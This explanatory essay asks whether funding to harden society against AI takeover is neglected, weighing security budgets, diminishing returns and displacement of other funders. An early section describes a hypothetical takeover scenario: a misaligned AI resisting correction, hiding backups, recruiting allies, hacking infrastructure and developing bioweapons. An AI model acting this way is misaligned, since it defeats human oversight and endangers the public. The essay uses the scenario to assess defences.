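# Is hardening society against AI takeover neglected, given existing government and industry security spending?

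## What is the objection that AI-oriented hardening is already well funded?

Hardening means strengthening the systems outside an AI, such as software, public health, infrastructure and institutions, so that an attack on them fails or does less harm. Some philanthropists fund it to reduce the danger of an AI takeover, in which AI systems gain so much power that people can no longer correct them or switch them off. Critics may agree about the danger but object that governments and companies already spend heavily on security, and that donations would do more in alignment research, the technical work of making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend.

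### The threat and two responses to it

AI companies are building systems that carry out long, complicated tasks on their own, but cannot yet specify exactly which goals those systems end up with. Almost any goal is easier to reach if a system stays switched on and has more money, computing power and influence, so a capable system with a goal its makers did not intend would have reason to resist correction. In *Risks from power-seeking AI systems*, the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours describes how such a system might succeed. Companies run a vast number of copies of it as workers. The copies earn money, hide backups of themselves and recruit human allies, and eventually hack critical infrastructure, develop biological weapons or seize automated weapons. When the researcher Joe Carlsmith asked reviewers in 2021 for the probability of this kind of catastrophe by 2070, their answers ranged from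 0.00002% to more than 77%.

Alignment research addresses the goals of AI systems. Anthropic, an AI company, trains its Claude models with a method called constitutional AI. Developers write a set of rules, the model finds and revises any of its answers that break them, and the developers then train the model further on the revised answers. If such methods work, the system won't attack, because it has no goal that an attack would serve. 80,000 Hours warns that these methods may stop working once models are too advanced for people to judge their answers.

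Hardening targets the means an attacker would use. An AI system that had designed a pathogen, for example, would still need somebody to make it. Laboratories can order custom-made DNA from commercial suppliers. One example in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence by a large group of experts, is screening that flags dangerous genetic sequences before anyone can order or produce them. Screening blocks that step whether the order comes from a rogue AI or a terrorist, and it requires no change to the AI model. *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI*, an essay on this kind of work, compares it to flood defences in climate policy, which countries build while also cutting emissions. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes such measures as a necessary part of managing AI risk, particularly where prevention is difficult.

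Hardening serves the wider aim of resilience, which includes detecting attacks, withstanding them and recovering afterwards. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) distinguishes adaptation from alignment by defining adaptation as reducing the expected harm from advanced AI while holding fixed what AI can do and how widely it has spread. It defines resilience as the capacity to adapt.

The argument about money depends more on a narrower term, AI-specific hardening, which is hardening whose value comes mainly from threats that advanced AI creates or greatly enlarges. A system that monitors a data centre for an AI running without its operators' permission qualifies, but offline backups do not, because protection against ordinary ransomware gangs already justifies their cost. DNA screening is a borderline case. It would be worth having without AI, and whether it counts as AI-specific depends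 on how much one thinks AI has enlarged the threat of engineered disease.

### How funders compare problems

The objection's reasoning comes from the importance, tractability and neglectedness framework. Holden Karnofsky developed the framework around 2013 at GiveWell Labs, according to *ITN framework*, an encyclopaedia entry on the EA Forum, a website for people who try to do good as cost-effectively as possible. GiveWell Labs later became Open Philanthropy and is now Coefficient Giving, one of the largest funders of AI safety work.

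Importance measures how much good solving a problem would do, tractability measures how much of the problem extra resources would solve, and neglectedness measures how few resources the problem receives relative to its size. Coefficient Giving's *Strategic Cause Selection* illustrates neglectedness by comparing cancer with tuberculosis. Cancer causes roughly eight times as many deaths but attracts roughly 100 times as much research money, so it receives about twelve times as much research funding per death. Those resources include business and government spending as well as donations, so existing security spending can be cited as evidence that AI-oriented hardening is not neglected.

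Owen Cotton-Barratt put the framework into mathematical form for 80,000 Hours in late 2014:

good done per extra dollar = (good done ÷ % of problem solved) × (% of problem solved ÷ % increase in resources) × (% increase in resources ÷ extra dollar)

The intermediate units cancel, leaving the good done per extra dollar. The last factor, neglectedness, is the percentage by which an extra dollar increases a field's resources. A gift of $1 million increases spending by 10% in a field that spends $10 million a year, but by only 0.001% in one that spends $100 billion. If the two problems were equally important and tractable, the gift would do 10,000 times as much good in the smaller field. To defend giving to the larger field, a donor would have to show that its problem is vastly more important or tractable, or deny that the $100 billion goes towards the problem in question.

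Defenders of hardening mostly take the latter course, and two warnings in 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* apply to it. The first is that a narrowly defined problem tends to look more pressing than a broad one, so a motivated person can change the verdict by redrawing the boundary. "Malaria" looks more pressing than "global health" for this reason, and "defence against rogue AI" will look more pressing than "cybersecurity". The second warning concerns "indirect effort", which is work on a neighbouring problem that happens to help. 80,000 Hours usually leaves it out of the neglectedness score and lowers the tractability score instead, because people working on the neighbouring problem will already have tried many of the promising ideas. A bank that fixes its software to keep out thieves also makes it harder for an AI to break in, so its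 spending has to be counted under either neglectedness or tractability.

### The objection in six premises

Set out in full, the objection runs:

1. The security fields that hardening belongs to, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and the protection of infrastructure, receive vast budgets from governments and companies.
2. Another dollar in those fields therefore does little.
3. Other funders would pay anyway for much of what a philanthropist would fund there.
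4. Alignment research is small.
5. Alignment research lacks people, and philanthropy can supply them.
6. Philanthropic money should therefore go to alignment research.

The move from premise 1 to premise 2 relies on diminishing returns. Funders take the best opportunities first, so later money achieves less. The standard example from 80,000 Hours is mass immunisation of children. It is extremely effective, but governments and large foundations already pursue it so vigorously that a new donor can probably do better elsewhere.

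For premise 3, the objector can point to the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit connected to the company that makes ChatGPT. By the time of the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, it had pledged $25 billion to a set of causes that includes technical solutions for resilience to AI. The foundation's *Resilience in the age of AI* commits it to work on biological and computer security. A donor considering either area now has to ask whether this much larger funder would have funded the same work anyway.

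On premise 4, 80,000 Hours estimated that about 300 people worked on catastrophic risks from AI in 2022. It cites a 2025 analysis that found 1,100, and suspects that the true figure is a few thousand. The Nature Conservancy, a single environmental charity, employs 3,000 to 4,000. These counts cover everyone working on major AI risks, so the number doing alignment research must be lower. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) estimates that philanthropy spent about 20 times as much on climate change in 2023 as on AI safety and security in 2024.

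Premise 5 draws on philanthropy's record of producing researchers. Coefficient Giving has paid for scholarships and career changes. It has also funded BlueDot Impact, whose online courses have trained more than 4,500 people, and MATS, which pairs newcomers with experienced mentors. MATS reports that 80% of its alumni go on to work in AI safety and security.

Abbey Chaver, who works at the same funder, made a version of the first half of the objection in *The AI Infrastructure Security Shortlist*, a survey of where computer-security skills would most reduce the danger from advanced AI. She judged that securing critical infrastructure was important but "relatively well-resourced with funding, talent, and awareness", and did not recommend it as a top priority. She also expected work on responding to AI's hacking abilities to attract more money from the US government and OpenAI.

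### The opposing view

Chaver's survey also contains some of the best evidence against this objection. She called the task of securing systems and computing power from rogue AI "very neglected", and thought it highly unlikely that anyone outside the AI safety community would take it up. She estimated that 150 to 200 people work on securing critical infrastructure, but only one to five work on the monitoring, logging and response plans that an AI company would need if one of its own systems began to run outside its control. Chaver made these estimates by listing organisations and guessing at the relevant staff in each, and she warns that she probably missed work that is not public. The estimates are rough, but the gap is wide enough that it would remain even if they were off by a good deal. Even the "well-resourced" line of work involves only a couple of hundred people. By comparison, *How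 do we convince more cybersecurity professionals to care*, a post by someone who has worked in AI security since 2020, puts the world's cybersecurity workforce at about 5 million.

The opposing view accepts premise 1 but denies that it settles the question. General security budgets pay for protection against thieves, hostile states and natural outbreaks. They cover the threats that come with advanced AI only by accident, if at all. Within philanthropy, Founders Pledge, which advises donors, regards resilience to AI as relatively neglected compared with alignment and governance (*Building global resilience to AI risks*). Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, similarly finds that research on losing control of AI deals almost exclusively with alignment and prevention.

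The general logic appears in *There can be highly neglected solutions to less-neglected problems*, a post on the EA Forum. According to the post, the world spends hundreds of millions of dollars a year on preventing nuclear war but only a small fraction of that on ways to feed people after one, such as growing food without sunlight. This solution is therefore highly neglected, even though the problem is much less so. *tlevin's quick takes*, also on the forum, adds that people who looked within extremely crowded fields have found important and surprisingly neglected areas.

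Readers of the original post made the good point that a neglected solution to a crowded problem may be neglected for a reason. One commenter, who works in biotechnology, described a start-up that has almost no competitors if one counts only firms using its particular technique, but a great many if one counts every firm selling tests that do the same job. Another pointed out that preserving rainforests, the post's own example of a neglected climate solution, belongs to one of the best-funded parts of climate philanthropy. That mistake shows how easy it is to assume that an area lacks funding, so anyone who claims that AI-specific hardening lacks funders has to check who is paying for what.

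The two camps also overlap more than the objection suggests. 80,000 Hours classifies monitoring, kill switches and information security as technical AI safety, alongside alignment methods. Some of the security work that Chaver calls neglected would count under that classification as part of the small field the objector wants to support.

### Where the premises come apart

Premises 2 and 3 are different claims, though they are easy to confuse. The claim that another dollar does little concerns marginal value, which is the good done by the next dollar rather than the average dollar. The claim that others would pay anyway concerns counterfactual effect, which is the difference between what happens with a grant and what would have happened without it.

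SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, is using a grant from the OpenAI Foundation to build an early-warning system meant to detect any pathogen, including ones nobody has seen before (*Building a three day early warning*). If the system would save many lives, a dollar spent on it does a lot of good. But another foundation might have been ready to pay for it, in which case the grant had less effect on outbreak detection than on what that foundation did with its money. Now suppose a company wants a tenth audit of a network that has already passed nine. Nobody else would pay for the audit because it is close to worthless, so funding it would change what happens but do almost no good.

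Testing premise 2 requires judging how much the projects that lack money would achieve with it, while testing premise 3 requires finding out what other funders plan to do. A budget total alone is not enough to test either premise. The two premises are also somewhat in tension, because other funders are most likely to fund the projects where a dollar achieves the most.

The conclusion also requires the problem to be tractable, a premise the list leaves out. A field can be small because its problem is hard. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers that 80,000 Hours cites, most respondents rated alignment as harder than other problems in AI. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) argues that even if alignment were solved, it could not prevent the harms alone, because many of them arise from interactions among AI systems, people and institutions. Even if that claim is too strong,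 a field's small size is a reason to fund it only if more money would lead to progress.

Part of premise 5 works against the objection it is meant to support. If alignment research is short of people, it may be unable to use more money, because a donor who pays for ten new posts gets little if nobody qualified applies. The premise helps the objection only through its other half, that philanthropy can supply the people. The training programmes are evidence for that, but Coefficient Giving also names finding a mentor as a frequent roadblock for newcomers, so each new trainee takes up the time of experienced researchers, who are already scarce.

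Alignment isn't the only field with this shortage. Chaver found that a lack of people was the main constraint on work to secure AI infrastructure, especially a lack of mid-career security engineers and specialists in the hardware and software that AI runs on. Premise 5 favours alignment over hardening only if a donor's money produces good alignment researchers more easily than good security engineers, and none of the six premises supports that.

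## How does money already in a field change what another dollar achieves?

Money already in a field can make a donation less valuable through diminishing returns and through displacement. Displacement happens when a grant pays for something another funder would have paid for, freeing that funder's money for other uses. A large budget is decent evidence of diminishing returns but weak evidence of displacement, since a government may spend billions on security without intending to fund the project a donor has in mind. The two effects therefore need separate estimates.

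### Logarithmic returns

A common assumption is that the good done in a field grows with the logarithm of the money spent there. Let S be total spending, V the good done, and k a constant that is larger for more important and more tractable problems. Then:

V = k ln S

The marginal value of a dollar is the rate at which V rises with S, which is the derivative:

dV/dS = k/S

Another dollar therefore does half as much good in a field with twice the spending. Each doubling of S adds the same amount, k ln 2 (about 0.69k), so going from $10 million to $20 million achieves as much as going from $10 billion to $20 billion. Anyone who scores neglectedness by the percentage increase in spending, and assumes that a field's size doesn't affect its tractability, relies on this curve.

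In *Areas of endeavour*, Cotton-Barratt explains why returns to a field could be logarithmic. He pictures a field as many separate problems whose difficulty varies over several orders of magnitude. He assumes that hard problems are on average as valuable as easy ones, and that no single solution is worth far more than the rest. Suppose, for illustration, that ten problems cost $1 million each, ten cost $10 million each and ten cost $100 million each, and that people solve the cheapest first. The three batches cost $10 million, $100 million and $1 billion. Each batch brings the same benefit as the one before but costs ten times as much, so total benefit grows roughly with the logarithm of total spending.

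The result holds even if funders don't know which problems are cheap to solve. Cotton-Barratt also finds roughly logarithmic returns for funders who know everything and start with the best ratio of benefit to cost, and for funders who know nothing and divide their money equally among all the problems. The ignorant funders' returns fall a little more slowly. In one of his models, with 100 equally valuable problems, raising the ignorant funders' spending from 200 units to 1,000 cuts the marginal return to about a quarter of what it was, where an exact logarithm would give a fifth. In a companion piece, *Part 4*, Cotton-Barratt (2015) finds support for the rule in data on drug approvals, the history of research and the fall in production costs as industries gain experience.

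He warns that the approximation can fail near the beginning or end of a field. Some AI-specific hardening is very near the beginning, including monitoring, where Chaver found only a handful of people working. As S approaches zero, k/S rises without limit, but the value of another dollar to a real team can't. A company that wants to watch for a rogue system around the clock gets little from one engineer until it can fill a whole rota, so returns may increase for a while before they diminish.

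Returns to security spending also may not follow the smooth decline in k/S, because an attacker needs only one way in. If nine out of ten DNA suppliers screen their orders, a determined attacker can try the tenth, so persuading that last supplier may do more good than persuading any of the others. Partial coverage still has some value, because most attackers are not that determined.

Even where returns do diminish, the smaller of two fields need not be the better buy. The EA Forum post *Is neglectedness a strong predictor of marginal impact* argues that diminishing returns are not enough to guarantee this, and may be less common than people assume. Oesterheld (2020), in *Complications in evaluating neglectedness*, points out that the curves for different problems can have different scales and shapes. A small change to the formula shows why scale matters:

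V = k ln(1 + S/c), so dV/dS = k/(c + S)

Here c is roughly the amount a field must spend before returns start to fall noticeably. Suppose two fields have the same k and a c of $1 billion, and one spends $10 million a year while the other spends $500 million. The smaller field has a fiftieth of the money, but its next dollar achieves only about 1.5 times as much as the larger field's, because neither has spent enough to use up its good projects. If c were $1 million, the ratio would be about 46. Nobody has measured c for any kind of hardening.

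Cotton-Barratt's argument concerns all the resources a field has absorbed so far, but the published budgets people apply it to usually cover one year. Companies have paid for computer security for decades, so an annual comparison understates how much more has gone into general security than into anything specific to AI. However, much of that old work protected software that nobody runs any more. Logarithmic returns are a reasonable first guess for a broad, established field with many unrelated problems, but a poor one for a task that a handful of people have just begun.

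### Which spending belongs in the total

Even if the logarithmic rule holds, the value of another dollar depends on which spending is counted in S. The research firm Gartner puts worldwide spending on information security in 2026 at about $247.5 billion, of which about $2.8 billion goes to securing AI systems. With k held fixed, using the smaller figure for S instead of the larger makes the next dollar nearly 90 times as valuable.

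The choice of S can reverse a donor's decision even though nothing in the world has changed. Suppose a donor is choosing between hardening computer systems and a rival field that receives $1 billion a year, and believes that doubling the effort on hardening would do ten times as much good as doubling it in the rival field. If S is $247.5 billion, a dollar for hardening does about 4% as much good as a dollar for the rival field, but if S is $2.8 billion, it does about 3.6 times as much.

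But holding k fixed while changing which spending S includes is a mistake, and both camps are prone to it. The constant k measures the importance of a problem, so S has to measure spending on that same problem. An objector who divides the value of preventing an AI takeover by everything that banks spend on stopping fraud combines a narrow k with a broad S, which makes hardening look worse than it is. A defender who counts all the ordinary crime that better software would prevent, but divides by AI-specific spending alone, makes hardening look better than it is.

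A more careful method first defines the problem, then weights each existing dollar by how much it helps with that problem. If the problem is attacks by advanced AI, S should include all AI-specific spending and some percentage of the rest. The table applies this method to Gartner's figures and counts the full $2.8 billion as relevant, which is generous because securing an AI system is not the same as securing society against one.

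| Share of other security spending that also protects against AI | Effective S | Value of the next dollar, relative to the top row |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | $2.8 billion | 1 |
| 1% | $5.2 billion | 0.53 |
| 10% | $27.3 billion | 0.10 |
| 100% | $247.5 billion | 0.01 |

General security spending is so large that if even 1% of it also protects against AI takeover, that nearly halves the value of the next dollar spent on hardening. Defenders of hardening therefore can't dismiss this spending as irrelevant, though objectors should count only the part that overlaps. That share depends on whether measures that stop human attackers also stop AI ones, a technical question that can't be settled from budget figures.

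### The argument over government money

Vasco Grilo and Johannes Ackva, who leads climate research at Founders Pledge, argued on the EA Forum about whether a philanthropist should count government spending at all. They were discussing nuclear war, and Grilo had compared spending on nuclear risk with spending on AI safety. For nuclear risk he used about $4 billion a year, an average based on 80,000 Hours' guess that the world spends $1 billion to $10 billion a year on preventing nuclear war, after discounting work that barely helps. He compared this with roughly $80 million for AI safety research in 2023, which he later raised to $114 million to include companies.

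Ackva objected that adding up different kinds of money is misleading. He argued that governments spend heavily on nuclear risk but civil society spends almost nothing, so many obvious things remain undone and extra philanthropic money should achieve a lot. He also thought the $4 billion figure was little more than a guess, and that a similarly loose count for AI might reach billions too if it included the officials who regulate technology.

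The MacArthur Foundation's withdrawal from nuclear security shows how much the estimated value of another dollar depends on which existing spending a donor counts. MacArthur had been one of the field's main private funders, and philanthropists gave about $47 million a year between 2014 and 2020, by Founders Pledge's count. If half of that money disappeared, then assuming logarithmic returns, a donor who counts only philanthropy would conclude that the next dollar had doubled in value, while a donor who counts all $4 billion in spending would put the increase at about 0.6%.

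Grilo defended counting total spending on a problem, whatever its source. He accepted that government and charitable dollars are not interchangeable, and that this narrows the gap between a problem with large public funding and one with none, but he maintained that a gap remains. He argued that anyone who counts only one source of money must also count only the part of the problem that source can solve. He also suspected that there was a reason nobody had done the obvious projects, and he expected returns to diminish with overall spending, since otherwise governments would already be funding the best philanthropic projects.

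He is right that the money counted must match the part of the problem being assessed, which is the same rule that k and S must describe the same thing. Under that rule, a field can't be called neglected merely because charities are absent from it. His last step is weaker, because governments would fund the best philanthropic projects only if they wanted what the philanthropist wants, knew about the projects and could pay for them. A defence ministry that cares about its own country's safety may pass over a project that mostly benefits foreigners, however good the project is.

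Ackva called this last step the crux. He replied that where governments spend a lot, many of the most valuable things a philanthropist can do are ways to challenge, advise or inform the government, which a government cannot pay for itself. A big public budget can make a donation to such work more valuable. If a $1 million project improves how 1% of a $100 million programme is spent, it affects $1 million of public money. If the programme grows to $10 billion and the project still improves 1% of the spending, it affects $100 million.

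This exception to the logarithmic rule applies only to work that steers public money, and only if the government acts on it. Much of hardening consists of work that governments can and do pay for themselves, such as patching software, stockpiling respirators and screening DNA orders. Their spending on that work counts toward S to the extent that it buys the same protection. Grilo thought that comparisons of total spending work best for whole problems, and that donors choosing among narrow projects should estimate cost-effectiveness directly.

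### When another funder would have paid

A direct estimate has to account for displacement, and global health charities offer the most developed method. GiveWell, which recommends such charities to donors, distinguishes displacement, which it calls "funging", from leverage, in which a grant causes other funders to spend money they would have used differently. In its invented example of leverage, a charity spends $5,000 on magic pills, which causes the government to spend $5,000 handing them out, and the pills save 1,000 lives. The government would otherwise have spent its $5,000 on something that saved 250 lives.

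GiveWell has treated cases like this in three ways. In 2011 it added everyone's costs together, which gives $10,000 for 1,000 lives, or $10 a life. From 2014 to 2016 it discounted the government's money by half, because that money would otherwise have been half as effective as the pills, which gives $7.50 a life. Since the end of 2017 it has counted only the charity's costs and subtracted the lives that the government's money would have saved anyway, which gives 750 net lives for $5,000, or about $6.67 a life.

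The current method best describes what the charity's decision changes, and it guards against fundraisers' common exaggeration that the money they attract from others is free. If the government's $5,000 would otherwise have saved 900 lives, the charity's net achievement would fall to 100 lives at $50 each, even though it attracted just as much money. Similarly, if a hardening project persuades a health ministry to install air filters in hospitals, and the ministry pays for them by cutting vaccination, the benefits of the lost vaccination must be subtracted from what the project achieves.

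Displacement calls for the reverse calculation. Let v be the good a project does per dollar, p the chance that others would pay for it if the donor did not, and u the good that the other funder's dollar does once it is free. With probability 1 − p, the donation makes the project happen. With probability p, the project would have happened anyway, and the donation only releases somebody else's dollar. The expected result is:

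net value per dollar = (1 − p)v + pu

If a project has v = 10, a 70% chance that others would pay, and freed money worth u = 1, its net value is 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 1 = 3.7. The donor loses almost two thirds of the project's apparent value but still does better than with a project worth 3 that nobody else would fund. So even when other funders would probably pay for a project, an objector must still show that the donor has a better alternative, which here means one worth more than 3.7.

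The value of u can matter as much as p. If the freed money goes to something worth 8, the same project has a net value of 8.6, so displacement reduces its value only slightly. *Giving Multipliers*, Flynn-Do's 2022 paper for Founders Pledge, works through the extreme case, where p is 1. A charity can use $100, a large donor is certain to supply whatever it lacks, and a smaller donor gives it $50. The charity ends up with $100 either way, so the small donor's effect is whatever the large donor does with the spare $50, and the net value is u. Among funders who share the same goals and information, u is the value of the best unfunded project, which may be quite high.

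Real funders disagree about which projects are best, as Flynn-Do acknowledges, and they react to one another much less mechanically. Some hesitate to supply a charity's whole budget, so a contribution from one donor can bring in another. A small organisation that gets enough money to start may grow enough to interest larger funders.

The value of a donation to hardening therefore depends partly on which funder it displaces. The OpenAI Foundation has committed to resilience, so a donor who pays for a biosecurity project the foundation would have funded probably frees money for another project of the same kind, and u could be close to v. A finance ministry might put the freed money into schools or tax cuts. Premise 3 of the objection weakens the case for giving least when it is true because a like-minded foundation would step in.

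GiveWell's *The fungibility question* compares two places where it could fund preventive malaria drugs for children. GiveWell estimates a 20% chance that one of the two largest malaria funders would pay if GiveWell didn't in Sokoto, a state in Nigeria, and a 65% chance in Togo. It also estimates that money freed at one of these funders, the Global Fund, does about 14% as much good as the drugs. If v is 1 and that 14% applies in both places, the formula implies that each dollar keeps about 83% of its value in Sokoto and 44% in Togo. GiveWell rates the programme in Sokoto at around 30 times the value of handing out cash, and the programme in Togo at around 11 times, so displacement explains much of the gap, but not all of it.

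These figures are more precise than the knowledge behind them. When a reader asked where the 20% and 65% came from, a GiveWell staff member called them "necessarily subjective guesses". GiveWell still guesses because it has to decide on each grant. A donor who refuses to pick a value for p is in practice assuming it is zero.

The formula can also lead a donor to count the same money twice. In the logarithmic model, v is k/S. If S includes the money that other funders are expected to bring next year, v is already lower because of it, and a high p would reduce the result again. It is safer to estimate v from the projects that lack funding now and use p for what others may do later.

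### When others would pay later

So far p has covered only whether others would pay, but often they would pay later. A government may build a defence after the first serious attack, in which case an earlier grant buys protection for the years before the government's defence is in place.

If another funder is certain to pay for a project eventually, a grant that pays for it now is worth about qv + u. Here v is the project's total value, q is the share of that value that comes before the other funder would have acted, and u is the value of what that funder does with the money it saves. Suppose a monitoring system would do 10 units of good, spread evenly over ten years, and a government would build it after three. Then q is 0.3 and, if u is 1, the grant is worth 4. If 80% of the danger falls in those first three years, the grant is worth 9. If the danger arrives only after the government would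 have built its own system, the grant is worth 1.

If p is the probability that others would pay, the full expression is (1 − p)v + p(qv + u). With p at 70%, the value in the earlier example rises from 3.7 if others would pay at once to 5.8 if they would pay after three years and the danger is spread evenly over time.

Money that arrives after a disaster is an extreme version of this, because much of what it could have bought in advance is no longer available. Suppose there is a 0.1% chance of a full-scale nuclear war in a given year, and governments would spend $1 trillion on the response. Expected spending on the response is then $1 billion a year, which might make the problem look well funded. But as Ackva points out, nobody can set up a hotline between Washington and Moscow once the two countries are at war. Factories also take time to build, however much money is available.

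Ackva was responding to the idea that a dollar spent before a catastrophe might be about 30 times as effective as one spent afterwards. The earlier dollar is wasted if the catastrophe never comes, so if the chance of catastrophe is 1%, preparation has to be more than 100 times as effective to come out ahead. Ackva thought the true ratio was probably in the thousands, and infinite for some measures. He offered this as a judgement, without a calculation, and one of his reasons was that a ratio of 30 would make most preparation for catastrophes a bad idea. That reason won't persuade somebody who doubts that preparation is worthwhile. The examples of things money can't buy later are more persuasive, and donors can check for them in each project.

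Sometimes a grant leads others to fund the same work later. GiveWell finds it plausible that one role of philanthropy is to show that a new kind of project works so that governments eventually adopt it, but it considers this outside its formal model because the effect is so hard to quantify. If a government would have built the monitoring system anyway, the donor can claim credit only for the early years, but if the donor's pilot persuaded the government to build it, the donor can also claim the later years, minus whatever the government's money would otherwise have achieved. Budgets look the same in both cases, with a small grant followed by a large public programme.

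### What researchers have measured

Nobody has measured how much new funding for hardening displaces money that others would have spent on it. The closest large body of evidence concerns foreign aid for health, where donors have long worried that finance ministries cut their own health budgets when aid arrives. Lu, Schneider and colleagues (2010), in *Public financing of health in developing countries*, studied 111 countries from 1995 to 2006. They calculated each government's own contribution as its total health spending minus the aid that passed through its accounts. They estimated how this contribution changed with aid, controlling for national income, the size of government, debt relief and HIV prevalence.

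The study found that a government's own health spending fell by $0.43 to $1.14 for every dollar of health aid it received. The lower estimates describe the immediate response, while the higher ones also account for how one year's budget carries over into the next. The higher estimates imply that aid might not increase total health spending at all. Aid to nongovernmental organisations had the opposite association, with governments spending $0.58 to $1.72 more of their own money on health for each dollar of such aid.

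The data were poor. A quarter of the International Monetary Fund's figures and more than a third of the World Health Organization's were missing, so Lu and colleagues estimated them statistically. Where both organisations had figures, the correlation between them was only 0.65. Lu and colleagues also recognised that some governments may have reported only their own spending when they were supposed to include aid. Subtracting aid from those figures would make it look as if aid had displaced government spending even where it had not.

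Within weeks, Roodman questioned the study's result in *Reasons to doubt new health aid study on fungibility*, noting that he may have written the software that produced it. He did not get the data and code until January 2012, and the *Lancet* published his critical letter that September, as he recounts in *The Aid Fungibility Debate and Medical Journal Peer Review* (Center for Global Development, 2012).

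Rajaie Batniji and Eran Bendavid withdrew another challenge to the finding. They had reanalysed the data and blamed the finding on outliers and questionable figures, but the model behind their reported results lacked the controls for fixed differences between countries that they said it contained. *Retraction* (Batniji and Bendavid, 2012) acknowledged that the corrected analysis gave an effect of similar size to the original. Murray, Dieleman and colleagues, who included two of the original researchers, stood by an estimate of $0.46 per dollar (95% confidence interval $0.24 to $0.67) in *More Data and Appropriate Statistical Methods Needed* (2013).

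The two sides ended up closer than this history suggests. In *Considerations in Assessing the Evidence and Implications of Aid Displacement*, Batniji and Bendavid (2013) accepted that displacement happens but stressed how much it varies, with some countries raising their own health spending as aid grew. They also saw displacement as a problem that isn't unique to poor countries. When the US federal government gives money to states, or states give it to local governments, the recipients divert between 10 and 75 cents of each dollar to other purposes. Batniji and Bendavid suggested that donors can reduce displacement by extending what a government already does instead of paying for activities it used to fund itself.

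Both groups agreed that the missing information was the value of the diverted money. Murray and colleagues wrote that nothing meaningful was known about where it went. In the formula, the health studies estimate something like p but not u. The aid is not wasted if a ministry responds to it by cutting its own health budget to build a water treatment plant.

More recent work points to a smaller effect. Federspiel and Borghi (2026), in *Aid, debt, International Monetary Fund conditionalities and domestic health financing*, examined 105 countries from 2005 to 2019. A 1% rise in health aid through the public sector was associated with a 0.026% fall in the government's own health spending the following year, with both aid and spending measured against national income. At the average levels in their data, that is a fall of roughly 16 cents per dollar of aid, compared with an immediate fall of 43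 to 46 cents in the older study. The result disappeared when they measured spending per person instead. They found no sign that aid through nongovernmental channels led governments to spend less.

This evidence gives premise 3 limited support. The studies found that aid displaced public money when it passed through a government's own accounts, where officials can anticipate it and plan around it. They found no such displacement from aid to organisations outside government, and most philanthropic grants for hardening go to nonprofits, universities and companies. The comparison is loose, since a biosecurity laboratory in Boston is very different from a clinic in Malawi, and donors may have favoured nongovernmental groups in countries where health budgets were already rising. The studies also measure how governments respond to donors, whereas a donor to hardening may be more likely to displace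 another foundation's money.

The most useful evidence of that kind of displacement comes from grants that a funder considered but did not make. GiveWell reviewed bednet distributions that the Against Malaria Foundation had considered and not funded, and found that other funders picked up some of them. It now estimates a 40% or so chance that a marginal distribution would go without money. Foundations that support hardening could likewise check what happened to the projects they rejected. For a given type of work, p is high if most of those projects found money elsewhere within a year or two and low if most never started, whatever the size of the surrounding budget.

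## How much do governments and companies spend on security, and on what?

Premise 1 of the objection, that the security fields already have vast budgets, is clearly true of cybersecurity but much less true of biodefence. Critical infrastructure has no single budget, because spending is spread across federal programmes, state governments and thousands of utilities. Most cybersecurity spending protects whoever pays for it, and very little of the money in any of the three fields is specific to AI.

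The table compares 2026 with forecasts and proposals for 2027. The world total is a Gartner forecast reported in Software Strategies Blog's *Security vendors are outgrowing Gartner's 12.7% forecast*, and the smaller forecast for securing AI systems is from Gartner (2026). The US figures for civilian departments come from GovWin IQ's *Civilian Agency Cybersecurity Budgets Vary Widely in the FY 2027 Budget* (2026), and those for the military come from MeriTalk, a trade publication. The homeland security figures come from the House Appropriations Committee's *Homeland Security Appropriations Act, 2026* and the Congressional Research Service's *DHS Budget Request Analysis*. The biodefence figures for 2026 come from ASPR (2026), the preparedness agency of the US health department, and those for 2027 come from its *FY 2027 President's Budget Request*. US budget years start in October, so the 2026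 budget year is over, but Congress has yet to settle the 2027 budget.

| Budget | 2026 | 2027 | Who pays | What the figure includes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information security, worldwide | $247.5 billion | $276.1 billion forecast (up 12%) | Companies and governments | Security software, services and network security |
| Securing AI systems, worldwide | $2.8 billion | $4.8 billion forecast (up 69%) | Mainly companies | Tools that protect and control the buyer's own AI |
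| US civilian cybersecurity | $12.5 billion | $12.2 billion proposed (down 2%) | US government | All civilian departments, including CISA |
| CISA | $2.6 billion | $2.5 billion proposed (down 4%) | US government | The civilian cyber defence agency |
| US military cyberspace activities | $15.1 billion | $20.5 billion proposed (up 36%) | US government | Protection of military systems, cyber operations and research |
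| BARDA | $1,050 million | $654 million proposed (down 38%) | US government | Development of vaccines, drugs and tests |
| Project BioShield | $850 million | $725 million proposed (down 15%) | US government | Purchases of treatments for biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear attacks |
| Strategic National Stockpile | $1,000 million | $938 million proposed (down 6%) | US government | Emergency stores of medicines and supplies |
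| Pandemic influenza | $308 million | $308 million proposed (unchanged) | US government | Flu vaccines and the capacity to make them |
| Hospital Preparedness Program | $240 million | Nothing proposed | US government | Help for hospitals to prepare for emergencies |
| Emergency preparedness grants | $3.8 billion | $3.8 billion in the House bill (unchanged) | US government | Grants and training for firefighters, first responders and emergency managers |

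The rows overlap, so adding them up would count some money twice. For example, CISA's budget is part of the civilian total, and governments buy from many of the vendors whose sales Gartner counts.

### What the cybersecurity money buys

Of the $247.5 billion, about $127 billion goes to software, $93.5 billion to services and $27 billion to network security. The largest product lines Gartner tracks include endpoint protection, which watches laptops and servers for malicious programs ($20.9 billion), and firewalls, which filter the traffic entering and leaving a network ($19.3 billion). The services are mostly consultants and outside teams who install security systems or monitor them for a customer. These figures exclude the wages of a company's own security staff, so total security spending is higher.

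Companies buy security to protect their own data, money and operations. Other people also benefit, since a bank with good security is less likely to leak its customers' details, but the bank chooses what to buy based on its own losses. Vulnerability management, which finds flaws in an organisation's systems and ranks them for repair, accounts for $4.0 billion, or under 2% of the total.

Gartner expects spending to keep growing every year, though more slowly, and to reach $372.8 billion in 2030. These estimates are rough. In July 2025, Gartner (2025) expected about $240 billion for 2026, almost $8 billion less than it does now. According to Software Strategies Blog, Gartner's total for 2027 differs from that of IDC, a rival research firm, by $86 billion. Premise 1 would still hold if Gartner's total were off by that much.

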